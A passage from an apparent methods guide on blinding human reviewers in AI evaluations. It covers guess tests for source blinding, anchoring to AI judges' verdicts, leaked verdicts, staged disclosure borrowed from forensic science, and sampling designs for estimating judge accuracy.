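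Individual graders' results varied widely around that 53% average. One grader got all seven right, and another, who used AI-detection tools, got all seven wrong. The second grader also separated the two AI answers from the five student answers perfectly, but swapped the labels. If all ten graders had guessed by tossing a coin, results this scattered would occur only about 2% of the time. One grader's guesses are unlikely to be fully independent of each other, which could account for some of the scatter. Even so, the average does not show that the blind held for every grader.

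In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists could recognise treatment plans written by GPT-5. Each plan listed ten steps for gradually facing situations that a patient fears because of their appearance. Three specialists rated 72 plans by GPT-5 and 18 by expert clinicians, believing that trainees had written them all. The researchers then told them that AI had written some of the plans and asked them to identify the AI's plan in each of 18 matched pairs. The three specialists identified 10, 6 and 1 correctly. Their total was 17 out of 54, compared with the 27 or so expected from guessing.

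A score of 1 out of 18 is too low to be bad luck. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the raters expected AI to do worse and attributed the weaker-looking plan to it. But the AI's plan always appeared at the top of the screen, so a rater who habitually picked the bottom plan as the AI's would also have been wrong nearly every time. Randomising the positions would have distinguished between these explanations.

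Even a perfect score on the guess test would not have shown that the ratings were biased. Because of the cover story, the specialists had no reason to think about AI while they were rating, and people can often recognise something once they are told to look for it. The cover story therefore gave the ratings some protection, which the test could not measure.

### Bang's blinding index

Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, introduced a common way to summarise such guesses. For each group of patients, or here for each source:

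Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / (all guesses, including "don't know")

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if there are as many correct guesses as incorrect ones, and −1 if every guess is incorrect. The medical-school graders guessed correctly on 27 of 48 student answers, so the index for those answers is (27 − 21) / 48, or +0.125. When reviewers choose between two responses, a guess about who wrote one determines the guess about the other, so a single index covers both.

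| Study | Correct | Incorrect | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues, pairs | 209 | 1 | +0.99 |
| Mehta and colleagues, student answers | 27 | 21 | +0.125 |
| Mehta and colleagues, AI answers | 9 | 11 | −0.10 |
| Jonathan and colleagues, pairs | 17 | 37 | −0.37 |

Researchers have not agreed on an index value at which a blind has failed. A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, treats an index of up to 0.30 as a success. A study of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, counts 0.2 or more as unblinded and −0.2 or less as "opposite guess". Small samples make these limits harder to apply. If the guesses are independent, the index for Mehta and colleagues' 20 AI answers has a 95% interval of roughly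 −0.54 to 0.34, which includes values that would fail by either standard.

The index for a single source can also mislead when reviewers favour one answer. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, discuss an acupuncture trial in which most patients believed they had received real acupuncture, whether or not they had. In the real acupuncture group, 33 guessed real and 11 guessed sham, giving an index of +0.50. In the sham group, 36 guessed real and 9 guessed sham, giving −0.60. The +0.50 reflects the patients' optimism, although read alone it would suggest a broken blind.

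Petroff and colleagues propose comparing the two groups' guesses directly. In that trial, 75% of the acupuncture group and 80% of the sham group guessed that their treatment was real, a difference of −0.05. In the medical-school study, graders guessed "student" for 27 of 48 student answers (56%) and 11 of 20 AI answers (55%). The difference is about 0.01, so the graders as a group could hardly tell the sources apart. The values of +0.125 and −0.10 mostly reflect a slight preference for answering "student".

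"Don't know" answers can also keep Bang's index low when every guess is correct. If 15 of 100 reviewers guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know, the index is only 0.15, which passes by both standards. The number of "don't know" answers also depends on how the team asks. Petroff and colleagues describe an ongoing heart trial in which 29% of patients at one hospital said they did not know which treatment they had received, compared with 72% at another. They therefore recommend making everyone guess, though they admit that some people may then not answer at all.

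### Did the orthodontic study's blind hold?

Ozcan and Allaf asked each of their three raters to identify which model wrote each of 30 answers that the rater had already scored. The options were Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and "unsure". The raters were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Ozcan and Allaf reported kappas of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20 and concluded that the blinding had worked.

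That conclusion is too strong. All three raters did better than the 33% expected from guessing, and their pooled accuracy was 42.3%. If the 90 guesses are independent, this is about 1.8 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual threshold for significance, with a 95% interval from about 32% to 53%. The raters could have known the source of about one answer in seven and guessed the rest, or almost three in ten if their true accuracy was at the upper end of the interval.

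The long Gemini answers show how a partial leak could produce such a result. They made up about 45 of the 312 answers. A rater who recognised all of them and guessed the model at random for the rest would be right about 43% of the time, very close to the observed figure. The raters may not have done this, but the test could not rule it out.

The 33% benchmark is also uncertain. Ozcan and Allaf excluded 48 of Gemini's Turkish answers, which broke off mid-sentence, leaving 120 answers from Claude, 120 from GPT-4o and 72 from Gemini. A rater who said "Claude" every time would be right on about 38% of a random sample of these answers. The 42.3% is less than one standard error above that.

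The reported 42% and 38% cannot be shares of 30 answers, because 11 correct would be 37%, 12 would be 40% and 13 would be 43%. Ozcan and Allaf do not say how they counted "unsure" answers. Dropping them might explain the figures, since 11 correct out of 26 is 42% and 11 out of 29 is 38%, but then there were fewer than 90 guesses. Publishing each rater's counts of correct, incorrect and unsure answers would have resolved this.

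### When quality becomes the clue

Reviewers may first decide that a response is good and then infer who wrote it, so a correct guess about the source does not always mean that the writing revealed it before they judged the response.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found a strong link between liking a work and believing a person made it. They analysed an online test in which blog readers judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named their favourite. The 9,152 people in the main analysis called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time. Other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to everyone, the gap was 22.1 percentage points.

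The gap was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). People were therefore more accurate than usual at identifying who made their favourite when it was a human, and less accurate when it was an AI.

People named their favourite last, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they already believed were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. They rated ChatGPT's poems (5.30) higher than those by human poets (4.18), and identified the author correctly only 47.3% of the time.

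This pattern could explain why some guess tests give results below chance and others give results close to 100%. If reviewers attribute the better response to a human, they will be right when the human did better and wrong when the AI did. In the pharmacotherapy study, evaluators identified ChatGPT's answer correctly in 209 of 210 pairs, and they would have been right in 207 if they had assumed that the worse answer was ChatGPT's. They could plausibly have recognised ChatGPT from the difference in length, but we cannot tell from their guesses whether they preferred the physicians' answers because they recognised ChatGPT, or identified ChatGPT because its answers were worse.

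An earlier study by the therapy-plan researchers fits the same explanation. Specialists rated experts' plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder clearly higher than GPT-4's, and they identified the AI's plans 67% to 94% of the time. In the later study, which used GPT-5, the ratings were nearly equal and specialists could not pick out the AI's plans. The studies covered different disorders and used different models, so the change in quality is only one possible reason the AI's plans became harder to identify.

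Chen and colleagues cannot say whether believing that a person made something increases enjoyment, or whether people take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. Some other impression, such as a sense of intention, could raise both, and people may also want their answers to be consistent. Collecting the rating first doesn't settle the question, because people may already suspect who the author is while rating.

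A useful check is to look only at pairs in which the reviewer rated both responses equally. If reviewers still guess the source correctly well over half the time, differences in those ratings cannot be the reason, and something else in the text is probably revealing the source. The evidence from pictures and poems may not fully apply to comparisons between models. Reviewers might credit the best response to whichever model they consider strongest, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

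### When to ask for the guess

Clinical trials face a similar problem, because patients who feel better may conclude that they received the real treatment. Petroff and colleagues advise asking patients which treatment they think they received soon after treatment, before its effects become noticeable but late enough for any leak to have occurred. The equivalent in a review of AI outputs would be to ask reviewers to guess the source before they judge the response. But that would tell them that the source matters and encourage them to look for clues while labelling.

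The best time to ask the reviewers themselves is after they have submitted all their labels and before anyone reveals the key. Mehta and colleagues waited until the grading was over. If reviewers have more packets to label, the question should wait until those are finished, since it will make them more alert to the source.

The team can run a cleaner test by giving the same responses to a separate group of people similar to the reviewers and asking them only to guess the source. This group can look for clues without affecting any labels. They may still infer the source from quality, and they will probably look harder than the reviewers did, so their accuracy is better evidence of how well people can guess the source from the text than of what the reviewers noticed.

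It also helps to ask reviewers for the reason behind their guess and how confident they are. "It was much longer than the others" suggests a leak that the team might fix, while "it was the better answer" suggests that the reviewer inferred the author from quality. In the medical-school study, the most common reason was "writing style", which is too vague to act on. Reviewers could also group responses by likely author without naming anyone, which would detect a reviewer who recognises a model's style but attaches the wrong name to it.

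The team should settle the wording and the analysis in advance. According to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*, neither has an established method, so a team that decides later could choose whichever calculation makes the blinding look most successful.

### If the blind has failed

The remedy depends on what gave the source away. Bringing in new reviewers works if a file name revealed it, but not if the writing style did, because they will probably recognise the style too. Adding responses from several similar models may help, because reviewers who can tell that an AI wrote a response will find it harder to tell which one.

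Discarding the items on which reviewers correctly guessed who wrote the response can create a bias of its own. Suppose a reviewer attributes every response they like to a human and every response they dislike to an AI. Their correct guesses will be the human responses they liked and the AI responses they disliked. Discarding those leaves only disliked human responses and liked AI ones, so the AI will appear to win every time, whatever the full results were.

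A better approach is to ask how large a bias would change the conclusion. If reviewers prefer one model in 52% of pairs, a slight preference for its maker could explain the whole lead. The pharmacotherapy evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 98.6% of pairs. In the experiment with Queneau's stories, showing readers the true labels moved their choices by 7.5 percentage points. Physicians may feel more strongly about a chatbot giving drug advice than readers do about one writing a story, but the effect would have to be many times larger to produce a 98.6% preference.

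When blinding fails, findings that someone else can verify are also more reliable than overall impressions. The evaluators reported factual errors in 23 to 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, compared with 4 to 12 of the physicians'. These counts are uncertain because the evaluators may have searched ChatGPT's answers harder, and they often disagreed about which answers contained errors. But one of ChatGPT's answers described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and any pharmacist can confirm that this is wrong without knowing who wrote it.

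## Hiding the AI judge's verdict and earlier human labels

Verdict blinding hides the judge's verdict and any earlier human label from the reviewer. It addresses a different problem from source blinding. A reviewer who knows the verdict may treat every model fairly and still be a poor check on the judge, because their label depends partly on the judge's.

### Labelling from scratch and approving a label

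A reviewer can label an item without seeing the AI judge's verdict, so that researchers can compare the two, or can look at the verdict and accept or reject it. Papers report both results as "agreement", but accepting a label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. A reviewer who would have given a response 3 out of 5 may accept a 4 from the judge.

In *RobustMAD* (2026), which tests small models as assistants for detecting anomalies, five experts checked 370 answers that GPT-5 had graded. They saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's score and explanation, then agreed or disagreed with the grade. The paper accepts that blind scoring would reduce the influence of GPT-5's grade, but argues that giving each answer five related scores is too laborious for experts and that a smaller sample would not be meaningful.

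The five experts were not among the 12 who had checked and refined the questions and reference answers. This protected against loyalty to the reference answers, but GPT-5's score on the screen could still influence the experts. They could have given only an overall score without seeing GPT-5's, which would have cut the work by about four-fifths. Or they could have scored a random quarter of the answers blind and approved GPT-5's scores for the rest, which would also have shown how much the two methods differed.

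### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. One proposed explanation is that people start from the number they saw and adjust too little.

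If the AI judge is usually right, an unsure reviewer who leans towards its verdict may produce more accurate labels, but those labels are less useful for checking the judge. Suppose a reviewer is unsure about 20 of 100 items and follows the judge's verdict on all of them. The reviewer and the judge will agree on all 20, whether the judge was right about 18 of them or only 8.

People also follow verdicts that contain no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with possible matches that software had supposedly scored for similarity. The scores were random, but participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the culprit.

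Asking reviewers to ignore a verdict they can see is unlikely to remove its influence. In *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in the justice system, Dror (2025) calls the belief that willpower can remove bias a common fallacy, and adds that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it.

Earlier scores can also influence AI judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave an earlier score. The earlier scores were random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note, and the largest drop was 0.71 points. In a follow-up test on one model and task, a warning to disregard the note did not reduce the overall drop. Because the note also called the text a revision, the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. Still, a team that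 uses a second AI judge should keep the first judge's verdicts out of the second judge's prompt.

### How far people follow a suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how seeing a model's suggestions affects the way people label text. In their preregistered experiment, 410 online workers produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" for someone whose workplace influenced their health decisions. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

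A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlighting on the answer form. Each worker took part in only one condition.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 workers chose | 24% | 56–65% |
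| GPT-4's labels that all 5 workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Workers adopted most of the suggestions in all three forms. They rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Highlighting led to unanimous choices most often, with all five workers choosing 38% of GPT-4's labels.

Unanimity rose here because five people had seen the same suggestion, although such a rise would normally suggest that the instructions had become clearer. Agreement between reviewers therefore can't reveal anchoring, since a shared anchor makes them look more reliable.

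The suggestions also changed how common a motive appeared to be in the conversations. Workers who saw no suggestions applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 excerpts, making it the least common of three personal motives for health decisions. Workers who saw the plain list of suggestions applied it to 19. A health department would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels about why people chose to get vaccinated.

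The suggestions did not appear to save time. Workers who saw them took longer than the control group, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

### The effect on the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4, with a measure called F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's uses that the model found. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

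F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts. Workers who cannot see the model's labels also apply it to 20 excerpts, but only 8 of them are ones the model chose. Precision and recall are both 0.4, so F1 is 0.4. Other workers, who can see the model's labels, accept 16 of the model's 20 and add the label to two more excerpts. Precision is now 16/20 and recall 16/18, so F1 rises to 0.84, although the model's labels have not changed.

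In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who saw its suggestions as a plain list. The largest rise was for "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Part of this rise could reflect better labels. Workers had 20 labels to consider and typically spent under a minute on an excerpt, so those without suggestions may have missed some that applied. Agreement between workers was only low to medium in a preliminary test, so the control group's labels are an uncertain standard. Workers with suggestions said they understood the task better, but they failed comprehension checks about as often as the control group. The experiment also had no independent measure of which labels were correct. Including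 some deliberately wrong suggestions would have helped to show how often workers followed suggestions whether or not they were right.

Even if the suggestions improved the labels, 0.79 is not a fair measure of GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels it was graded against.

### Whether experts resist better

The workers were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might be harder to sway. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four policy experts, who assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another by correcting GPT-4's labels. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, averaged 0.44 without its suggestions and 0.72 with them.

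All four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its labels, but the increase varied widely. One expert's kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62. Each expert worked on different transcripts in the two conditions, so differences between the transcripts may explain some of this variation. The study shows that seeing GPT-4's labels can influence experts, but four people are too few to estimate how large the effect is for a typical expert.

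Unlike the online workers, these experts saved time. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute, excluding one expert delayed by interruptions. This may be partly because the experts were correcting labels on long transcripts, while the online workers had to answer the same questions about every excerpt with or without suggestions. The time saved by approving labels therefore seems to depend on the task, and a team should measure it before giving up blinding to save time.

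In an earlier stage of the study, four experts drew up the list of topics. Two started from GPT-4's list, mostly merged or deleted its entries, and ended with 12 topics, while the two who started from nothing ended with 27. The final list they all agreed on had 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed, including "Policing & Surveillance". People who write the categories for a review should therefore do so before they see any that a model has proposed.

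### Citation support at TREC 2024

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs shared tests of search systems. In one 2024 test, systems had to answer questions and cite a source for each sentence. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of whether the cited passages supported the sentences. Each judgment was full, partial or no support.

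The human judges labelled from scratch for 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label for another 14. The kappas and the last three rows below are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Humans agreed when GPT-4o chose "no support" | 76% | 84% |
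| Humans agreed when GPT-4o chose "partial support" | 33% | 59% |
| Humans agreed when GPT-4o chose "full support" | 66% | 76% |

The 16-point rise in agreement can't be attributed to anchoring alone, because the two conditions covered different topics. The 14 topics may have been easier to judge, or their human judges may have had standards closer to GPT-4o's. Having thousands of pairs doesn't solve this problem, because they come from only 36 topics. Randomly dividing each topic's pairs between the two conditions would have prevented it.

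Still, the pattern looks like anchoring. Agreement rose most for "partial support", the label that is easiest to argue for or against. Humans rejected GPT-4o's most serious errors about as often when they could see its label. They chose "no support" where GPT-4o had chosen "full support" in 6.3% of pairs, compared with 5.9% when they labelled from scratch. People who defer to a plausible label but still reject an obviously wrong one would produce this result.

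Higher agreement on individual pairs did not bring higher agreement about which systems were best. Thakur and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For one of their two scores, tau was 0.88 when reviewers labeled from scratch and 0.79 when they were shown the label. It also fell for the other score. Noise may fully explain the drop, since rankings based on 14 topics are noisier than rankings based on 22. Still, these results give a team that only needs to rank systems little reason to show reviewers the verdicts.

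### Asking a third person about the disputed items

Thakur and colleagues also asked who was right when the human and GPT-4o differed. They drew about 15 disputed pairs from each topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person label them from scratch. Among pairs from the scratch condition, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the first human's 31%. In the other condition, the figures were 52% and 37%.

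In the scratch condition, the third person's corresponding kappas were 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the first human. The second value is about what random labeling would produce, but the researchers had chosen only pairs on which the first human and GPT-4o disagreed, so whenever the third person agreed with one, they disagreed with the other. The sample also excluded the many easy pairs on which all three might have agreed.

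An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a human and an AI judge give yes-or-no labels to 1,000 items, with both answers equally common, and they agree on 900. A third person accepts their shared label on 890 of those, then sides with the human on 50 of the 100 disputed items and with the judge on the other 50. The third person agrees with each of them on 94% of all 1,000 items, a kappa of 0.88, but each kappa is zero on the 100 disputed items.

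In the TREC scratch condition, the human and GPT-4o disagreed on 44% of pairs. GPT-4o's 20-point lead applies only to those pairs, because on all others the third person must agree with both or with neither. Over the full set, the lead would be about 9 points, which is far less stark than the contrast between 0.29 and −0.03. Reviewing only disputed pairs also leaves out any errors that the human and GPT-4o shared, so it can't show how accurate either of them was overall.

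The third person's siding with GPT-4o also doesn't prove that GPT-4o was right, because two lenient raters will tend to agree against a strict one, whoever is correct. When GPT-4o differed from the human in the scratch condition, it gave the more generous label about 70% of the time. The third person was generous too, and chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs.

Some of the first human labelers' errors are easy to verify, however. Thakur and colleagues found cases in which the human missed a claim stated outright in the middle or at the end of the cited passage. They also found errors by GPT-4o, which in one case did not distinguish police from security specialists.

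### Verdicts that leak without being displayed

A team can delete every verdict from the packet and still reveal them through its choice of items. If reviewers learn that the packet contains only responses the judge flagged as unsafe, they know the verdict on every item. When they are unsure about a response, they then have a reason unrelated to its text to call it unsafe.

Firearms examiners faced a similar problem in a 2023 proficiency test, in which they compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One was an easy case from a different type of firearm, but 19% of the answers for the other three wrongly reported a match. The examiners' professional association investigated and found that some had assumed at least one bullet must match. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that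 this expectation probably led other examiners to see a similarity that wasn't there. Expectation was not the only cause, because some examiners had also misunderstood their laboratory's rules on inconclusive results.

Scurich and Albright point to the same problem in real casework. A US database that links images of bullets and cartridge cases sends out possible matches with a note that an examiner must confirm them. A request to "confirm these failures" would put a reviewer of AI outputs in the same position. It is better to give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged items and tell them that the packet contains both, without giving the proportions.

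Other leaks are easier to fix once someone has noticed them:

- **Rationales.** Deleting the verdict is pointless if the judge's explanation stays. "The cited study does not mention this drug" reveals the verdict as clearly as "unsupported" does.
- **Group names.** The hard packets that Shekkizhar and colleagues built had three groups of items: those that divided two judges, those that both had called genuine and those that both had called not genuine. In a packet like this, a column naming each item's group would give away the verdict for two of the three, so that column belongs in the key.
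- **Order.** A list sorted by the judge's score reveals roughly what each score was. Fingerprint software creates the same problem when it ranks possible matches, and *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a unit that is considering removing the scores and shuffling the list. It adds that the idea needs more research.
- **Interim results.** A reviewer who hears halfway through that "the judge has been too harsh so far" knows which way the remaining disagreements are likely to go.
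- **Requests to look again.** If the team returns only the items on which a reviewer and the judge differed, and the label is a yes or no, the reviewer can work out every verdict. Returning some items on which they agreed as well prevents this.

Comments, initials or a half-filled spreadsheet can reveal earlier human labels, which may carry more authority than a machine's. Scurich and Albright describe the only study of how firearms examiners check each other's conclusions. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disputed 2% of conclusions, blind ones would dispute about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study used real cases with no known answers, so it can't show whether the extra disagreements were correct.

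Dror reports that in 2024 an Oregon court refused to admit testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because the second examiner had known the first one's conclusion. An adjudicator who sees the reviewers' labels before deciding could be influenced in the same way.

### What hiding the judge's reasoning costs

Verdict blinding can keep reviewers from catching their own mistakes, because the judge may have noticed something they missed. The humans at TREC overlooked sentences in the passages they were reading. A judge's rationale could have pointed them to the right line, which they could have confirmed in seconds. If the reviewer never sees the rationale, an avoidable human error goes into the reference label and the researchers count it as the judge's error.

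Forensic scientists have dealt with the same conflict by controlling when examiners receive information instead of withholding it. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed such a procedure for DNA evidence in *Sequential Unmasking*. An analyst who knows a suspect's DNA profile may read an unclear crime-scene sample in a way that fits it. The analyst therefore first interprets the sample without seeing any known person's profile, and records which genetic markers are present, how many people contributed, how likely it is that the test missed something, and which markers would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording that result. A separate case manager handles the background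 information.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, developed this into a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, explain that examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the reference material, but only within limits, and they must document any changes. A later version also ranks the information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners should start with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them.

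### Staged disclosure in a review of AI outputs

The same approach works for an AI judge's verdicts. Reviewers label the whole packet before seeing any verdicts, and the software locks those labels. It then reveals the verdicts and rationales and lets reviewers change a label if they give a reason. The file keeps both labels, the reason and the time of the change.

Locking a reviewer's labels for the whole packet before revealing any verdicts is safer than revealing each verdict as soon as its item is labelled. Reviewers would otherwise learn what the judge tends to penalize. After seeing it reject ten answers for missing citations, they might start looking for missing citations too, and their later labels would no longer be independent of the judge's.

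The software can also reveal the judge's output in stages. If the judge's rationale quotes a passage from a source document, the software can show that passage before the verdict. Reviewers then have a chance to spot the relevant detail in the passage without knowing the verdict.

Agreement between the judge and the reviewers should be calculated from the labels locked before the reviewers see the verdict. With yes-or-no labels, seeing the verdict gives reviewers a reason to reconsider only the items on which they disagree with the judge, and any change to those labels increases agreement. Suppose reviewers first match the judge on 80 of 100 items, then change their labels on 12 of the other 20. Agreement rises to 92%, but no one has rechecked the 80, where the reviewers and the judge may have made the same mistakes. Reporting only the 92% would bring back the problem that blinding was meant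 to prevent.

The logged reasons help the researchers decide which label changes to trust. Another person can check a reason such as "I missed the second paragraph, which states the dose." The team could decide in advance that a reason with nothing to check, such as "On reflection, the judge has a point," is not enough to change a label. If five of the 12 changes rest on checkable facts, the researchers can correct those five reference labels and leave the other seven unchanged. They should still publish agreement before and after the corrections.

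People who see the evidence first may still change their conclusions when they receive other information. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) asked participants to determine the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. Participants who started with the autopsy findings changed their conclusions to fit the background information they received later. The change may be partly reasonable, since an autopsy often can't establish how such a death came about. But the result shows that a revised label can depend heavily on what the reviewer saw last, which is a good reason to keep the first label.

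Critics of sequential unmasking also questioned whether it was necessary. In a reply to Krane and colleagues, the biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that no one knew how often this kind of bias affected DNA results, so laboratories that adopted the procedure could not tell whether it had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the studies Krane and colleagues cited had tested students instead of qualified examiners. They agreed that more research was needed, but thought it unwise to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to a bias found in so many other settings.

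A team reviewing AI outputs can answer Wells's objection for its own project by giving the same responses to two groups of reviewers. It can randomly assign some reviewers to see the judge's verdicts from the start and others to label blind, then compare how often each group agrees with the judge. If the difference is small, having reviewers approve the judge's labels may be good enough for later rounds. If it resembles the rise from 40% to more than 80% among Schroeder and colleagues' workers, approval rates are weak evidence of the judge's accuracy.

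## Choosing which outputs to review and correcting the judge's score

Hiding the source and the verdict from reviewers helps prevent biased labels, but a team can still report an accuracy several points too high if it gives them the wrong items. With a well-chosen sample, the team can correct the judge's score as well as check it.

### Random and stratified samples

Suppose an AI judge has screened 10,000 chatbot answers for unsafe advice and flagged 800 of them. The true figures, which the team does not know, are as follows.

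| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Judge did not flag | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, here 320 of 400, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it does not flag, here 9,120 of 9,600, or 95%. The judge classifies 94.4% of all answers correctly, but only 40% of its flags are correct.

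A simple random sample gives every answer the same chance of selection, so its proportions differ from those of the full set only by chance. It can estimate any of these figures, but cases that are rare in the full set are also rare in the sample. A random sample of 100 of these answers would contain about four unsafe ones, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

For a stratified sample, the team divides the answers into groups and draws a chosen number from each, for example 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers. About 20 of the flagged ones would be unsafe, which gives a usable estimate of how often a flag is right.

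But the packet no longer resembles the full set, so figures calculated directly from it will be wrong. The judge would be right on only about 70 of the 100 items. It would probably have flagged all the unsafe answers in the packet, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%, and left about 50 of the 80 safe ones unflagged, for an apparent specificity of 63%. To correct this, the team weights each group by its real size. Each flagged answer in the packet stands for 16 in the full set, and each unflagged one for 184. The same effect explains why one judge scored differently on the hard and natural-prevalence packets of Shekkizhar and colleagues.

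Weighting cannot make up for reviewing too few answers from a group. Reviewers would most likely find no unsafe answers among the 50 unflagged ones, but a true rate of up to about 6% could also produce that result. In the full set, 6% of the unflagged answers would be more than 500 missed unsafe answers, so the judge could be catching nearly all the unsafe answers or fewer than half. A team that worries most about missed cases should fill most of its packet with unflagged answers.

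### Reviewing only the disagreements

Some teams send reviewers only the items on which the judge disagrees with a benchmark's existing label. On a yes-or-no item, one of the two must be wrong, so this method is good for finding bad labels, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy well.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the judge and the benchmark agree on 900, of which both are right on 840 and wrong on 60. On the other 100, the judge is right on 55 and the benchmark on 45. The judge's true accuracy is therefore (840 + 55) / 1,000, or 89.5%.

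Suppose reviewers label the 100 disputed items correctly, and the team replaces the benchmark's label wherever the reviewers agree with the judge. The judge now matches the corrected benchmark on 900 + 55 = 955 items, so the team reports an accuracy of 95.5%. This is six points too high because it counts the 60 shared errors, which nobody examined, as correct.

Before the correction, the judge agreed with the benchmark on 90% of the items, only half a percentage point from its true accuracy. That was partly luck, because the 60 shared errors and the 55 disputes settled in the judge's favor almost cancelled out. But correcting only the disputed items can never lower the score, just as label changes made after reviewers see the verdicts can only raise agreement. Even reviewers who decided by coin toss would side with the judge about 50 times and raise its score to about 95%.

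As in the TREC re-assessment, the disputed items are enough to compare the two. The judge leads 55 to 45 on these items, so it is one percentage point more accurate overall (89.5% against 88.5%).

To estimate accuracy, reviewers also need to label a random sample of the agreed items, mixed in with the disputed ones. In a sample of 150 of the 900 agreed items, they would find about 10 shared errors, which implies about 60 in all 900.

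| What reviewers label | Judge's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (agreement with the benchmark) | 90.0% |
| The 100 disputed items | 95.5% |
| The 100 disputed items and a random 150 of the agreed ones | 89.5% on average |

The last estimate has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points. A simple random sample of 250 from all 1,000 items would have the same margin, so labelling every disputed item did not improve precision. The judge errs far more often on disputed items, but there are so few of them that 60 of its 105 errors are in the agreed group. Using the 250 labels on about 45 disputed and 205 agreed items would reduce the margin to about 2.9 points. Labelling every disputed item makes more sense if the team wants to repair the benchmark or compare it with the judge.

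### Discrepant analysis in medicine

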